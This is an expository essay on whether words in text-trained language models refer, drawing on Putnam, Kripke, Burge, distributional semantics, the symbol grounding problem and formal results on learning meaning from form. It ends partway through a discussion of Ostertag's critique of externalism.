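# Meaning and reference of concepts in language models trained on expert-written text

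## What is it for a word to refer, and how do people use expert terms they do not understand?

A word refers when it picks out something in the world. "Beech" picks out a kind of tree, and "arthritis" a kind of disease. Most people who use these words could not say precisely which trees or which disease they refer to, yet they use them successfully. How they do this is a central question in the philosophy of language. In recent years, philosophers and computer scientists have asked the same question about language models, which are computer systems that learn to produce text from very large collections of human writing, much of it by specialists.

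The philosopher Hilary Putnam wrote in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975) that he could not tell an elm from a beech. His concept of each was the same, roughly that of a common deciduous tree. If a speaker like that points at an elm and calls it "a beech", he says something false. But if "beech" meant only what he associates with the word, his remark would be true, since an elm is a common deciduous tree. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, take the falsehood as evidence that the word still refers to beeches when he uses it, even though he could not identify one.

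The *extension* of a general term like "beech" is everything the term correctly applies to, in this case all beeches. (Putnam admits that this is an idealisation, because many things are borderline trees.) *Reference* is the relation between a word and what it picks out, which may be one person, as with a name, or a kind or a property. *Meaning* is wider than either. If every creature with a heart also has a kidney and vice versa, then "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" have the same extension but differ in meaning. What meaning includes beyond extension was traditionally called the "concept" that a speaker associates with the word.

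A word can also refer to one thing while the person using it is talking about another. In *Naming and Necessity*, his 1970 Princeton lectures, Saul Kripke imagines two men who see Smith in the distance and mistake him for Jones. One asks what Jones is doing, and the other answers that he is raking the leaves. Kripke allows that in some sense they are referring to Smith, but "Jones" has not become a name for Smith. Jones is the *semantic* referent, the thing the word itself picks out, and Smith is the *speaker's* referent, the thing the speaker has in mind. General terms behave in much the same way. *Semantic Deference and Groundedness* (Thuns, 2020) describes someone who confuses cucumbers with courgettes and reports that there are courgettes in the fridge. If the fridge holds only cucumbers, the report is false, even though the speaker bought those cucumbers and was thinking of them.

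### The view that beliefs fix the referent

Putnam and Kripke attacked the view that a speaker's beliefs determine what their words refer to. Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell treated a proper name as shorthand for a description. On their account, anyone who uses "Napoleon" can give a description such as "the emperor of the French who lost at Waterloo", and the name refers to whoever fits it. Later philosophers, including John Searle, loosened this to a cluster of descriptions, so that the name refers to whoever fits enough of them.

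Kripke thought the arguments for this view were very powerful. Nobody alive can point at Napoleon, so it is hard to see what besides knowledge about him could connect the name to the man. The view also explains how people could discover that Hesperus is Phosphorus. Both names refer to Venus, but "Hesperus" goes with a description of a light in the evening sky and "Phosphorus" with a description of a light in the morning sky.

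Putnam found that the same picture of general words rests on two assumptions. The first is that knowing a word's meaning is just being in a certain psychological state, one that presupposes nothing outside the person. The second is that meaning determines extension. Together they entail that two people in exactly the same psychological state must use a word with the same extension.

### Names and their histories

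In Kripke's simplest counterexample, a speaker knows too little about a person to identify him uniquely. The man in the street may describe Richard Feynman as "a physicist or something", which fits thousands of people, but he still uses "Feynman" as a name for Feynman.

The description view has a worse problem when the speaker's information fits somebody else. Many people have heard only one thing about Kurt Gödel, that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Kripke imagines that an unknown man named Schmidt did the work, and that Gödel got hold of the manuscript and took the credit. On the description view, these people would then be referring to Schmidt when they say "Gödel". Kripke replies that they would still be referring to Gödel and saying false things about him. Giuseppe Peano is a real example. Many people know him only as the discoverer of the Peano axioms for the natural numbers.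 Richard Dedekind discovered them first, but nobody concludes that "Peano" has been a name for Dedekind.

A defender can try a safer description, such as "the man to whom people commonly attribute the proof". This is circular as an explanation of reference, because people can attribute a proof to Gödel only if their word "Gödel" already refers to him.

Kripke explains reference by a chain of communication instead of by descriptions. Parents name a baby and talk about him to friends. Other people pick up the name and pass it on, until it reaches someone who has never met him and knows almost nothing about him. That speaker still refers to him because the chain leads back to him. Reference depends on the actual chain, not on the speaker's memory of it. Someone who learned "Cicero" from people talking about the Roman orator refers to the orator, even if he wrongly thinks he got the name from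 an acquaintance who uses it for a German spy.

Kripke called this a better picture rather than a theory, and he acknowledged its gaps. Not every causal chain preserves reference. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark has a causal link to the emperor but now uses the name to refer to the aardvark. Kripke therefore adds the condition that, on learning a name, the hearer must intend to use it with the same reference as the person who passed it on. This condition puts a mental state back into the account, which will matter a good deal for language models.

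### Water, gold and the division of linguistic labour

In his best-known argument, Putnam imagines a planet, Twin Earth, that is exactly like Earth except that the liquid in its lakes and taps is not H₂O but a compound with a long chemical formula, abbreviated XYZ. In ordinary conditions nobody can tell the two liquids apart, and the inhabitants call theirs "water". Putnam then considers an English speaker on Earth in 1750, before anyone on either planet knew the chemistry, and a counterpart on Twin Earth who is identical down to his feelings and inner monologue. The Earth speaker's "water" has H₂O as its extension, and his counterpart's has XYZ. Since their states of mind match but the extensions differ, the two traditional assumptions cannot both be true of the word.

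Putnam uses the example of gold to answer the objection that in 1750 "water" covered any clear drinkable liquid that fills lakes, and that chemists later narrowed the word's meaning. Suppose Archimedes had a piece of metal that passed every test of his day but that a modern laboratory would reject. He would have called it gold, and Putnam says he would have been wrong, because he meant that the metal had the same underlying nature as ordinary gold. If someone had shown him that it melted or conducted differently from other gold, he would have begun to doubt it himself.

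This depends on people using such words with that aim, and on there being one underlying nature to find, which is not always the case. "Jade" covers two chemically different minerals, and Putnam says that if H₂O and XYZ had both been plentiful on Earth, there would have been two kinds of water.

The 1750 story involves no experts, since nobody on either planet could have told the liquids apart. Some people can tell elms from beeches, though, and everyone else relies on them. Putnam called this the *division of linguistic labour*. Many people wear gold rings and care whether the gold is real, but only a few need to know how to test it, and the community has the test because those few do. He compares such words to a steamship, which takes a crew, whereas philosophers had thought of all words as being like hammers, which one person can use. Nothing in an ordinary speaker's head fixes the extension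 of such a word, which is why Putnam said that "meanings" just ain't in the head.

### Arthritis in the thigh

Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, extended the argument from words to thoughts. In his example, a man has many ordinary and mostly true beliefs about his arthritis, such as that he has had it for years and that it hurts more in his wrists than in his ankles. He also comes to believe that it has spread to his thigh, and tells his doctor. The doctor replies that this is impossible because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The man is surprised, gives up the belief and asks what might be wrong with his thigh.

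Next, Burge keeps the man's physical history, his pains, and the words he hears and says the same, and changes only his community. There, doctors and dictionaries also apply "arthritis" to various rheumatoid ailments outside the joints, so the man uses the word correctly. Burge concludes that the man in this imagined community has no thoughts about arthritis, since neither that word nor any other he knows means arthritis there. On this reading, the content of his beliefs is different even though his body and inner experience are the same.

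This goes further than Putnam's slogan. A Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews piece on *Foundations of Mind*, a volume of Burge's essays, credits Burge with correcting the slogan by arguing that the thoughts in the two people's heads differ, and that outside facts help determine which thoughts they are.

De Brabanter and Leclercq (2023), in *From Semantic Deference to Semantic Externalism to Metasemantic Disagreement*, stress that when the patient is corrected, he accepts that he meant the standard medical sense of the word all along and does not defend his own. This counts against the objection that he had a private notion covering thighs as well as joints and was right according to that notion. His response shows *deference*, which is using a word to mean whatever others, usually experts, mean by it.

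Deferring to others about what a word means is different from trusting them about the facts. Thuns considers a patient whose doctor diagnoses arthritis but turns out to understand the disease poorly. The patient relied on him for the diagnosis, but she would hardly agree that she had used "arthritis" to mean whatever he mistakenly took it to mean. She relied on medicine at large for the word's meaning. Whether deference fixes reference is still disputed.

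Philosophers group all these cases under *externalism*, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the user's mind. The relevant facts differ from case to case. The reference of "Peano" would change if the name had a different history, and the reference of "water" would change if the stuff in the lakes were different. For "arthritis", it would be enough for doctors and dictionaries to define the word differently.

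Experts therefore play different roles for different words. On De Brabanter and Leclercq's account, a speaker who uses "arthritis" defers to the definition the experts have settled on. With "water", experts only stand in for the nature of the substance, which future experts may know better. Every chemist alive could therefore be wrong about what counts as water, but it is much harder to see how the whole medical profession could be wrong about its own definition of arthritis. A word like "game" has no experts, and common usage determines what it applies to. Real terms do not always fit neatly into one of these groups. Putnam points out that some diseases, such as tuberculosis, turned out to have a hidden common cause, while others turned out to be only a cluster of symptoms.

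### Two kinds of competence

A speaker must still know something about what a word refers to. Putnam imagines someone who points at a snowball and asks whether it is a tiger, and we would not say that this person has acquired the word. English speakers must know the *stereotype* of a tiger, the conventional idea of a big striped cat, and must be able to tell tigers from leopards, but they need not be able to tell elms from beeches. How much a speaker must know depends on the culture and the topic. Putnam describes an invented tribe whose members do not count as knowing their word for elm until they can recognise one.

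Diego Marconi's *Lexical Competence* (1997) distinguishes two skills involved in knowing a word. *Inferential competence* is skill in relating words to other words, such as giving a definition, finding a synonym, or concluding from "this is an elm" that it is a tree. *Referential competence* is skill in applying words to the right things, such as picking out the elm in a row of trees or naming the tree in front of you. Someone can be strong in one and weak in the other, like a forester who spots elms at a glance but can say little about them, or a reader who has studied elms only in books and may not recognize one. Putnam had a little inferential competence with "elm" and "beech" but no referential competence for telling the two trees apart, and he held that his words still referred to them. If he is right, neither skill determines that "beech" refers to beeches, though a speaker needs some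 of at least one to count as having the word.

### What a language model is

Mandelkern and Linzen define language models as machine learning systems that capture the statistical distribution of word sequences in a collection of texts. Software first cuts the text into *tokens*, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed list; a long technical term may take several. The model turns each token into a *vector*, a list of numbers, often thousands of them. Layers of arithmetic then adjust each vector based on the tokens around it, and the model assigns every token on the list a probability of coming next. To produce text, the software picks a likely token, adds it to the end and runs the model again.

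The model acquires this ability in *pretraining*. Over trillions of tokens of existing text, it predicts each next token, and an algorithm slightly adjusts its internal settings, which number in the billions or more, to make the actual next token more probable. In *post-training*, developers train the model further on sample answers, ratings of its responses and tasks with checkable results, so that it answers questions instead of continuing a document. Many current models also learn from images, but the puzzle about reference is sharpest for a model trained only on text, such as one trained on what botanists wrote about beeches that has never perceived a beech.

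A language model's output can still include the facts that beech bark is smooth and grey and that elm leaves are lopsided at the base, details Putnam could not have given. By the arguments above, those facts are not what would make the model's word "beech" refer to beeches. Fluent output does not settle the matter either, because something that refers to nothing can produce a perfectly formed sentence. Putnam's later example was an ant whose path in the sand happens to trace a picture of Winston Churchill. *The Brain in a Vat Argument*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that Putnam drew from such cases the principle that a term refers to an object only if there is an appropriate causal connection between them.

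In Mandelkern and Linzen's example, ants at a picnic leave a trail that looks like "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", just as a text message with the same words arrives from Luke, who is taking a logic class. Luke has made a false claim about Peano, but the ants have claimed nothing, even though anyone passing can read their trail as English. Mandelkern and Linzen ask only whether a model's words refer, and leave open whether the model itself refers to anything, as a speaker does. When a model prints "This is a beech", it is not obvious whether the word "beech" is like Putnam's, which refers to beeches although he could not recognise one, or like the ants' trail, which only looks like words.

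## How does training on text shape what a term means inside a model?

Before training, a language model's parameters are random, and its vector for "beech" is no closer to the one for "elm" than to the one for "arthritis". If the model learns only from text, any meaning "beech" acquires inside it must come from how people have used the word in sentences.

### Counting neighbours

The linguists Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth argued in the 1950s that a word's surroundings carry information about its meaning. Their idea is now called the *distributional hypothesis*: words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings.

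An invented corpus shows how this works. Suppose it contains 1,024 pairs, each consisting of a word and another word that occurs near it. "Beech", "elm" and "arthritis" each appear in 32 of these pairs. Raw counts are a poor guide to meaning, because a word such as "common" turns up near almost everything. *Pointwise mutual information*, or PMI, corrects for this by comparing how often a word $w$ and a context word $c$ occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

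$$\mathrm{PMI}(w,c)=\log_2\frac{p(w,c)}{p(w)\,p(c)}$$

"Tree" appears in 64 pairs, so by chance it would appear next to "beech" about twice. In this corpus it appears there 16 times, which is eight times as often, so the PMI is log₂ 8 = 3. The table gives the counts, with the PMI in brackets.

| | tree | smooth | lopsided | joint | inflamed | common |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| beech | 16 (3) | 8 (2) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 (0) |
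| elm | 16 (3) | 0 | 8 (2) | 0 | 0 | 8 (0) |
| arthritis | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16 (3) | 8 (2) | 8 (0) |
| all words | 64 | 64 | 64 | 64 | 64 | 256 |

If we treat the PMI of pairs that never occur as zero, as is common practice, each row becomes a vector. The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how close the terms are, from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (the same direction). It is 9/13, or about 0.69, for "beech" and "elm", and 0 for "beech" and "arthritis".

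Without the "smooth" and "lopsided" columns, the rows for "beech" and "elm" would be identical. Putnam was in roughly this situation, since he associated the same description with both words. The two columns that separate the trees come from people who have looked closely at bark and leaves. Expert text therefore strongly affects where a term ends up, but the table doesn't mark those writers as experts, and a common mistake would enter it in the same way.

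### From counting to prediction

Language models do not build such a table. In pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the model's settings, written $\theta$, to lower the *next-token loss*:

$$L(\theta)=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log_2 p_\theta(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ in a text of $T$ tokens, and $p_\theta$ is the probability the model assigned to that token given the tokens before it. A token with probability 1/2 adds one bit to the sum, and a token with probability 1/16 adds four.

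In the invented corpus, "smooth" makes up 1/16 of all context words but 1/4 of those near "beech". When "smooth" follows "beech", a predictor that uses only overall frequency has a loss of four bits, while one that uses "beech" has a loss of two. This two-bit difference is exactly the PMI of the pair. Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg showed in 2014 that word2vec, an early network trained to predict neighbouring words, was in effect compressing a table of PMI values.

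A language model predicts each word from all the text before it, so training shapes how it represents whole claims as well as single words. After "Arthritis is an inflammation of the", the next word is probably "joints", and after "Bronchitis is an inflammation of the" it is probably "airways". A model can predict both correctly only if its internal state differs between the two diseases in a way that bears on where they occur. The same holds for symptoms, treatments and the conclusions people draw from a diagnosis. But the loss measures how well the model's predictions match the text, not whether the text is true. If most writers credit Peano with the axioms that Dedekind discovered first, a model lowers its loss by doing the same.

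The text also comes from many people who believe different things. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, describe what a model learns as an average over writers, $p(z)=\mathbb{E}_{w}[p(z\mid w)]$, where $z$ is a text and $w$ is what its writer believes about the world. For example, "We swung our swords" is more likely to come from a Viking hero than from someone reviewing a coffee maker. The model never observes $w$, so to predict well it has to infer from the earlier words what sort of person is writing. Its predictions after a technical term can therefore differ between a case report and a forum post.

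### One word form, many vectors

A count table has a single row for "stress", whether the writer was an engineer or a psychologist. The *transformer*, the network design behind most current language models, also starts with one vector for the token wherever it occurs. Its layers then change that vector by a step called *attention*. For the token at position $i$, with vector $h_i$, a layer computes a query $q_i$ and compares it with a key $k_j$ for that token and each earlier one. It turns the results into weights that add up to 1 and uses them to mix in a contribution $v_j$ from each token:

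$$a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m\le i}\exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})},\qquad h_i'=h_i+\sum_{j\le i}a_{ij}\,v_j$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in a query or key. Training determines how the layer computes queries, keys and contributions.

Suppose word vectors had only two entries, the first high in mechanical contexts and the second high in emotional ones, and "stress" started at (1, 1). In "The engineer calculated the stress", if 0.8 of the attention weight falls on "engineer", which contributes (2, 0), and the rest falls on words that contribute nothing, the new vector for "stress" is (1, 1) + 0.8 × (2, 0) = (2.6, 1). In "The divorce caused her stress", the same weight on a word that contributes (0, 2) gives (1, 2.6). The two vectors for "stress" started identical, and after one step their cosine is 0.67. Real models repeat this over dozens of layers with vectors of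 thousands of numbers, and a single entry rarely has such a clear interpretation.

A model's parameters produce a different vector for "stress" in each context, and the vectors for an engineer's use of the word and a psychologist's can be far apart. Unlike a dictionary, the model has no single place that holds the word's meaning.

### How concepts form during pretraining

Some developers publish *checkpoints*, copies of a model saved at intervals during training, so researchers can study how these vectors develop. *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) examines how models learn to match verbs to singular and plural subjects. In Pythia-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, accuracy rose from near chance to above 90 per cent between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training.

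To see what had changed inside the model, Bayazit and colleagues trained a second network, a *crosscoder*, to describe the vectors from several checkpoints using one shared list of features. They then estimated how much worse the model would be at choosing verbs without each feature. Some of the features that mattered at 1 billion tokens responded to pieces of spelling, such as the "-ists" in "elitists". By 4 billion, there was a feature for plural nouns that denote people. Another responded to compound nouns, particularly in scientific writing, such as "pair correlation function". A feature for nouns formed from verbs, like "reaction", became important only later. The important features generally shifted from the form of words to the kinds of words they are, though the researchers labelled each feature by reading the passages that activated it most, so some labels may be wrong.

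Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, studied how the next-token loss drives concept learning. They followed 12 concepts, some grammatical (such as parts of speech) and some semantic (such as broad categories of noun), through 19 checkpoints of two Pythia models. For each concept they trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the concept off the model's vectors, and noted which directions the probe relied on. They then measured how sensitive the loss was to small changes along those directions, compared with random directions, and subtracted the same measurement for a control task with arbitrary labels. They call the result *Concept Energy*. A high value means that prediction depends heavily on the part of the vector that carries the concept.

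Concept Energy usually reached its first peak before the probe improved most steeply. This was true for 11 of the 12 concepts in the smaller model and 9 of the 12 in the larger. For categories such as part of speech, the peak mostly came within the first thousand of 143,000 training steps. For some other concepts, especially those related to word frequency, the energy rose again much later, after the probe's score had levelled off. The loss may therefore still be acting on a concept that a probe can already find.

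These results fit the account above, that categories form because they help prediction. But they concern broad categories in small models, and neither study followed an individual expert term. The word "arthritis" appears far less often than plural nouns do, so its meaning may well form later and less evenly.

### Meaning as conceptual role

Training on text shapes how a term relates to other terms inside a model. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that a concept gets its meaning mainly from such relations. These make up its *conceptual role*, the pattern of inferences and associations that links it to other concepts.

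One of their examples is "postage stamp". A stamp could be made of glass, be a barcode, or exist only online, though most people picture a small piece of gummed paper. Nobody has considered all the possible stamps, so they argue that a list of referents cannot fix the concept. All these stamps share a role, which is that you pay for one and attach it to a letter so that someone will deliver it. When credit cards changed what "payment" covers, people's understanding of "stamp" changed too. They also point to phrases like "perpetual motion machine", which people understand even though no such machine could exist.

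Scientific terms suit this view well. Following the philosopher Ned Block, Piantadosi and Hill use the example of $f=m\cdot a$, which relates force, mass and acceleration without defining any of the three on its own. Most people who use the equation can say little about what forces ultimately are, but their thoughts about force are still meaningful. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) summarize the argument in *Agentic Large Language Models* using the terms "prime number" and "quark". People learn both terms from definitions, proofs, equations and explanations, not from someone pointing at an example, and a language model trains on the same kinds of material.

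Piantadosi and Hill argue that text can reveal conceptual roles because those roles produced the text. Astronomers could work out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements because gravity caused them, and a learner might similarly work back from sentences to the relations between concepts that led people to write them. They also cite a mathematical result that the shape of a many-dimensional system can sometimes be reconstructed from a record of a single variable over time. Colour provides some direct evidence. They report work in which a model trained only on text recovered much of the geometry of colour space, and other work in which a few examples were enough to line up a model's relations with the real ones.

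The argument succeeds in separating meaning from reference, but it is less clear that conceptual role can also supply reference. Piantadosi and Hill write that having the right relationships between concepts "allows you to determine the reference". That is plausible for stamps, since anything that does a stamp's job is a stamp. It is harder to defend for "beech", because in Putnam's example one role went with two different extensions. A botanist's richer description avoids that problem but not the problem of Twin Earth, where "water" has the same role on both planets but refers to different substances. Piantadosi and Hill partly allow for this by treating reference as an optional aspect of a concept that matters for some words and not for others. But it does matter for the names of natural kinds and diseases, which make up much of expert vocabulary.

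*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) argues that even if inference gives words their meaning, some of those inferences have to begin in perception, as when someone sees an animal and says "this is a cat", or end in action.

### The Chinese dictionary

The worry that words defined only by other words never connect to anything in the world is older than language models. Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, imagines someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Each entry leads to more unfamiliar characters, in what he calls a merry-go-round. He thinks it is impossible to learn Chinese as a first language this way, but difficult and perhaps possible to learn it as a second. People who decipher ancient scripts do something similar, using a first language and their experience of the world.

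Harnad's solution was to *ground* some of the words in sensory experience. A learner who can recognise horses and stripes by sight can learn "zebra" from a verbal definition, so not every word needs its own connection to experience. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) examines the structure of the dictionary to find how small a set of words a reader must already understand in order to work out all the rest.

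Harnad's argument may not apply to language models. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) note in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that he aimed it only at symbolic AI, in which programs manipulate symbols by explicit rules. He saw neural networks as part of the solution. But he had in mind networks that learn to categorise sensory input, whereas a text-only model receives only tokens. Its vectors hold much more information than dictionary entries, including degrees of similarity between words, but they too are built entirely from relations between words. Some philosophers reply that what matters is whether training has given the model's states the function of tracking things in the world.

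### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020) argue in *Climbing towards NLU* that no system, including a language model, can learn meaning from training on form alone. They define *form* as observable language, such as marks on a page, and *meaning* as the relation between forms and the communicative intents that people use them to express. These intents are about something outside language.

In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen anything on land, but it learns to predict B's replies well, and one day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk well. Then A describes a coconut catapult she has invented and asks for suggestions. The octopus doesn't know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to, so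 it replies with a phrase B often used, "Cool idea, great job!" Later, a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to defend herself. Bender and Koller say that A, if she survived, would then realize she was not talking to B.

Bender and Koller tried this on GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. One of its answers was to punch the bear and run to the store. They also asked it to complete "Three plus five equals" and got seven, six, ten, five and a reply with no number. They wrote that the sum was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, beyond any pure language model.

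That prediction failed almost at once. The same year, OpenAI described GPT-3, a model pretrained only on text that could add two-digit numbers when given a few examples. In 2022, Piantadosi and Hill cited models that solved complex quantitative problems. Today's models give sensible advice about bears and could discuss the design of a catapult at length.

Some of the other apparent successes are weaker evidence against Bender and Koller. They also imagined a model asked to run Java programs after training on Java code alone, and one asked to answer questions about photographs after training on text and unconnected photographs. Current models can do both tasks, but their training text includes programs together with their results, and many have trained on images paired with captions. Bender and Koller explicitly said that additions like these could provide some meaning. The arithmetic example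 is clearer evidence against them because the model had only text.

Another part of Bender and Koller's argument does not depend on models failing at tasks. The octopus has never encountered a coconut and could not pick one out from a row of objects, however fluently it talked about coconuts. Bender and Koller wrote that if a system trained only on form came to translate accurately, the surprising conclusion might be that accurate translation does not require understanding. They could say the same of a model that answers well about bears and catapults. This reply protects the argument from counterexamples, but it also means that lacking "meaning" in their sense no longer predicts what a model will be unable to do.

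The octopus certainly lacks referential competence with "coconut", but Putnam lacked it with "beech", and his word still referred to beeches. So the surviving part of the argument does not by itself show that the octopus's "coconut" fails to refer. To show that, we would need to identify something Putnam had and the octopus lacks, such as intentions or membership of a community. On the broader issue, van Duijn and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which language technology researchers split about evenly over whether a model trained only on text could understand language in any non-trivial sense.

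### What can be proved about learning from text

Bender and Koller called it hopeless to reconstruct intents from forms alone. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) try to establish mathematically how much a learner can reconstruct. They start with the assertions programmers write into their code, which state that two expressions have the same value. People tend to assert what they believe, so assertions in text give clues about meaning. To find the limits of such clues, Merrill and colleagues imagine a learner that can ask as often as it likes whether two expressions have the same value in a given context, and always gets a correct answer.

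Their first theorem covers languages in which an expression has the same value wherever it can occur, as "2+2" does in arithmetic. The learner always succeeds on these languages, using a simple method. For each expression, it goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, checks whether each one has the same value as the expression, and records the position of the first one that does. "2+2" and "4" get the same number, and "5" gets a different one. The learner can then tell which expressions are equivalent by comparing their numbers.

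The second theorem covers languages in which values vary with context. It uses a family of small programs that check whether a number $n$ is less than a hidden number $M$, where $M$ may be infinite. If the learner has asked about finitely many values of $n$, the largest being 1,000, and each time the answer was that $n$ is less than $M$, those answers fit both an infinite $M$ and $M=1{,}001$. The two languages differ at $n=1{,}001$, which the learner has not tried. However many questions the learner asks, there is always some pair of languages it cannot tell apart, so no general method works.

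The theorem has limited implications for real models because it requires perfect performance on contexts of any length. Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues note that if $n$ has a maximum, the learner can find $M$ quickly by repeatedly halving the range. They prove nothing about natural language, though they expect it to be harder than code.

The 2022 paper by Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen reaches a more favourable result for entailment. A sentence $x$ *entails* $y$ if $y$ is true in every possible situation in which $x$ is true. They begin with writers who choose at random among the sentences they believe. For such writers, $x$ entails $y$ exactly when

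$$p(xy)=p(xx)$$

that is, when a writer who has just said $x$ is as likely to go on to $y$ as to repeat $x$. Take "John has at least two cats". Anyone who believes it also believes "John has a cat", so the two continuations are equally likely. "John has exactly two cats" is less likely, because some of those writers think he has three.

Real writers try to be informative and brief, as the philosopher Paul Grice observed, so the authors also model speakers who weigh the information in a sentence against its cost. For them the condition becomes

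$$\frac{p(xy)}{p(x\,\text{end})}=\frac{p(yy)}{p(y\,\text{end})}$$

where "end" means that the writer stops. If $x$ entails $y$, then saying $y$ after $x$ is just as pointless as saying $y$ twice, and comparing each with the chance of stopping cancels out the effort of saying $y$. A model that had learned the probabilities of such text perfectly would therefore contain all the facts about entailment.

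The result depends on that perfection, and on writers who gain nothing from repeating themselves. Applying the test by simple counting would take a corpus of about $10^{10}$ sentences for four-word sentences, roughly the size of GPT-3's training data, and about $10^{17}$ for ten-word sentences. A model can generalise beyond counts, but the formula relies on the probability of saying the same thing twice. Such repetition is rare in real text, so ordinary training does little to make the model's estimate of that probability accurate.

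Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, applied the test to real models, including GPT-2 and the Llama family. The scores distinguished entailed sentences from non-entailed ones well above chance on the broad collections of sentence pairs, and generally did so better in models that predict text better. In one model they tracked through training, the signal on three of those collections rose sharply at around a billion tokens. But the test mostly worked in reverse, because entailed sentences were more likely than the theory predicted. People repeat themselves, for instance when they explain something. In samples from sources such as Wikipedia, news and reviews, the text just before a sentence entailed it between 0.2 and 1.9 per cent of the time, far more often than the theory allows. Models therefore do pick up signs of entailment in text,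 although the theory was wrong about the form those signs take.

All these results concern relations between expressions. The learner in the first theorem finds out that "2+2" and "4" have the same value, but not which number it is. A learner of entailments could discover that "this is a beech" implies "this is a tree" without being able to tell which things are beeches or trees. If we consistently swapped the possible situations with one another, every sentence would be true in different situations, but every entailment would stay the same.

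The Twin Earth thought experiment also applies to training. Suppose that in 1750 the two planets had produced exactly the same books, letters and newspapers, and that someone trained a model on each collection, starting from the same random settings. The loss and every adjustment would be the same, so the two models would end up identical. If Putnam is right, the writers on one planet were referring to H₂O and those on the other to XYZ. If the word "water" in the two models' output also differed in reference, the difference would have to come from the source of the text, because nothing inside the models could account for it.

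## Can a model's words inherit their reference from the people who wrote the training text?

If two identical models could differ in what their word "water" refers to, the difference would have to come from the people who wrote their training text. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that those people are the right place to look. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The words in the training text have histories of use that connect them to things in the world.
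2. Someone who uses a word needs no contact with its referent, no true beliefs about it and no ability to recognise it. The right connection to the word's history is enough.
3. So a model's isolation from the world does not show that its words fail to refer. The open question is whether the model belongs to a speech community whose use of the word traces back to the referent.

Mandelkern and Linzen respond to the objection that a model receives only form, and that form cannot determine reference. They agree that an arrangement of symbols does not determine what it refers to. But people used the strings in the training text to talk about things, and that history bears on what the strings refer to, whether or not the model has access to it. Luke, the logic student, has no access to it either. If he has read only one sentence about Peano, which wrongly credits Peano with the incompleteness proof,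 his word "Peano" still refers to Peano. A model that trains on the same sentence and then prints something similar is no more ignorant of Peano than Luke is.

This doesn't prove that the model's word refers, and Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim that it does. In the published version of the paper, they ask whether the model's use of "Peano" traces back to him by the right kind of chain, and they think belonging to a speech community would secure such a chain. Their evidence that models belong to one is that current models interact in ways that look linguistically ordinary, which makes them more like Luke than like the ants. Members of a community may also need some ability to draw inferences with a word, but models are good at that sort of thing.

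A speaker may also have to intend, at least implicitly, to use a word as the community does. This requirement is harder to settle, and Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether models can have such an intention. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that people can intend to refer to something while knowing nothing about its nature, so externalism removes the need for that knowledge but not for the intention.

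### Izzy

Mandelkern and Linzen close with a thought experiment about Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the outside world is a screen that displays text and responds to his brainwaves. He learns to use it well and sends messages like "Get me out of here!" and "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Mandelkern and Linzen expect most people to say that Izzy has joined our speech community and has referred to Peano.

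Izzy, like Bender and Koller's octopus, knows coconuts only through messages. If Izzy's "coconut" refers, then lack of contact with coconuts can't be what stops the octopus's word from referring. But Izzy is a person. When he asks someone to let him out, we assume that he wants to leave and is trying to reach whoever is reading. The example removes his contact with the world but not his desires or his intention to communicate. It is therefore good evidence that a word can refer without such contact, but rather weak evidence that a language model belongs to the community.

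### Why water and not oxygen?

In *Language Models and Externalism*, Ostertag (2025) rejects *naïve externalism*, his name for the view that a word's history generally *grounds* its reference, that is, makes the word refer to what it does.

His argument relies on a theory of explanation in which every "why" question means "why this rather than that?" Following the philosopher Peter Lipton, he holds that a good answer must cite a difference between the two cases. His example is paresis, a disease that only people with untreated syphilis develop. Suppose John has paresis, and José and Maryan do not. "John had untreated syphilis and they didn't" explains the contrast, even though only about one in ten people with untreated syphilis get paresis.

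Externalists have a good explanation of why "water" refers to H₂O rather than to XYZ, the look-alike liquid on Twin Earth, because H₂O figures in the history of our word and XYZ does not. But this doesn't explain why "water" refers to H₂O rather than to oxygen. Oxygen was also present wherever people used the word in the presence of H₂O, so every causal chain that leads back to water also leads back to oxygen.

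Ostertag tries several repairs. One is that ordinary speakers defer to chemists, who use "water" when H₂O is present, but oxygen is present then too. Another is that chemists use the word only for *pure* samples of H₂O. This would rule out oxygen, since a pure sample of water is not a pure sample of oxygen, but chemists also ask for a glass of drinking water. Restricting the claim to scientific communication helps a little, but leaves open how ordinary speakers defer to exactly those uses and not to the others. Even in the laboratory, use of the word varies. A chemist who wants more warm water for a bath will accept the normal mix of isotopes, while one running an isotopically sensitive experiment will not.

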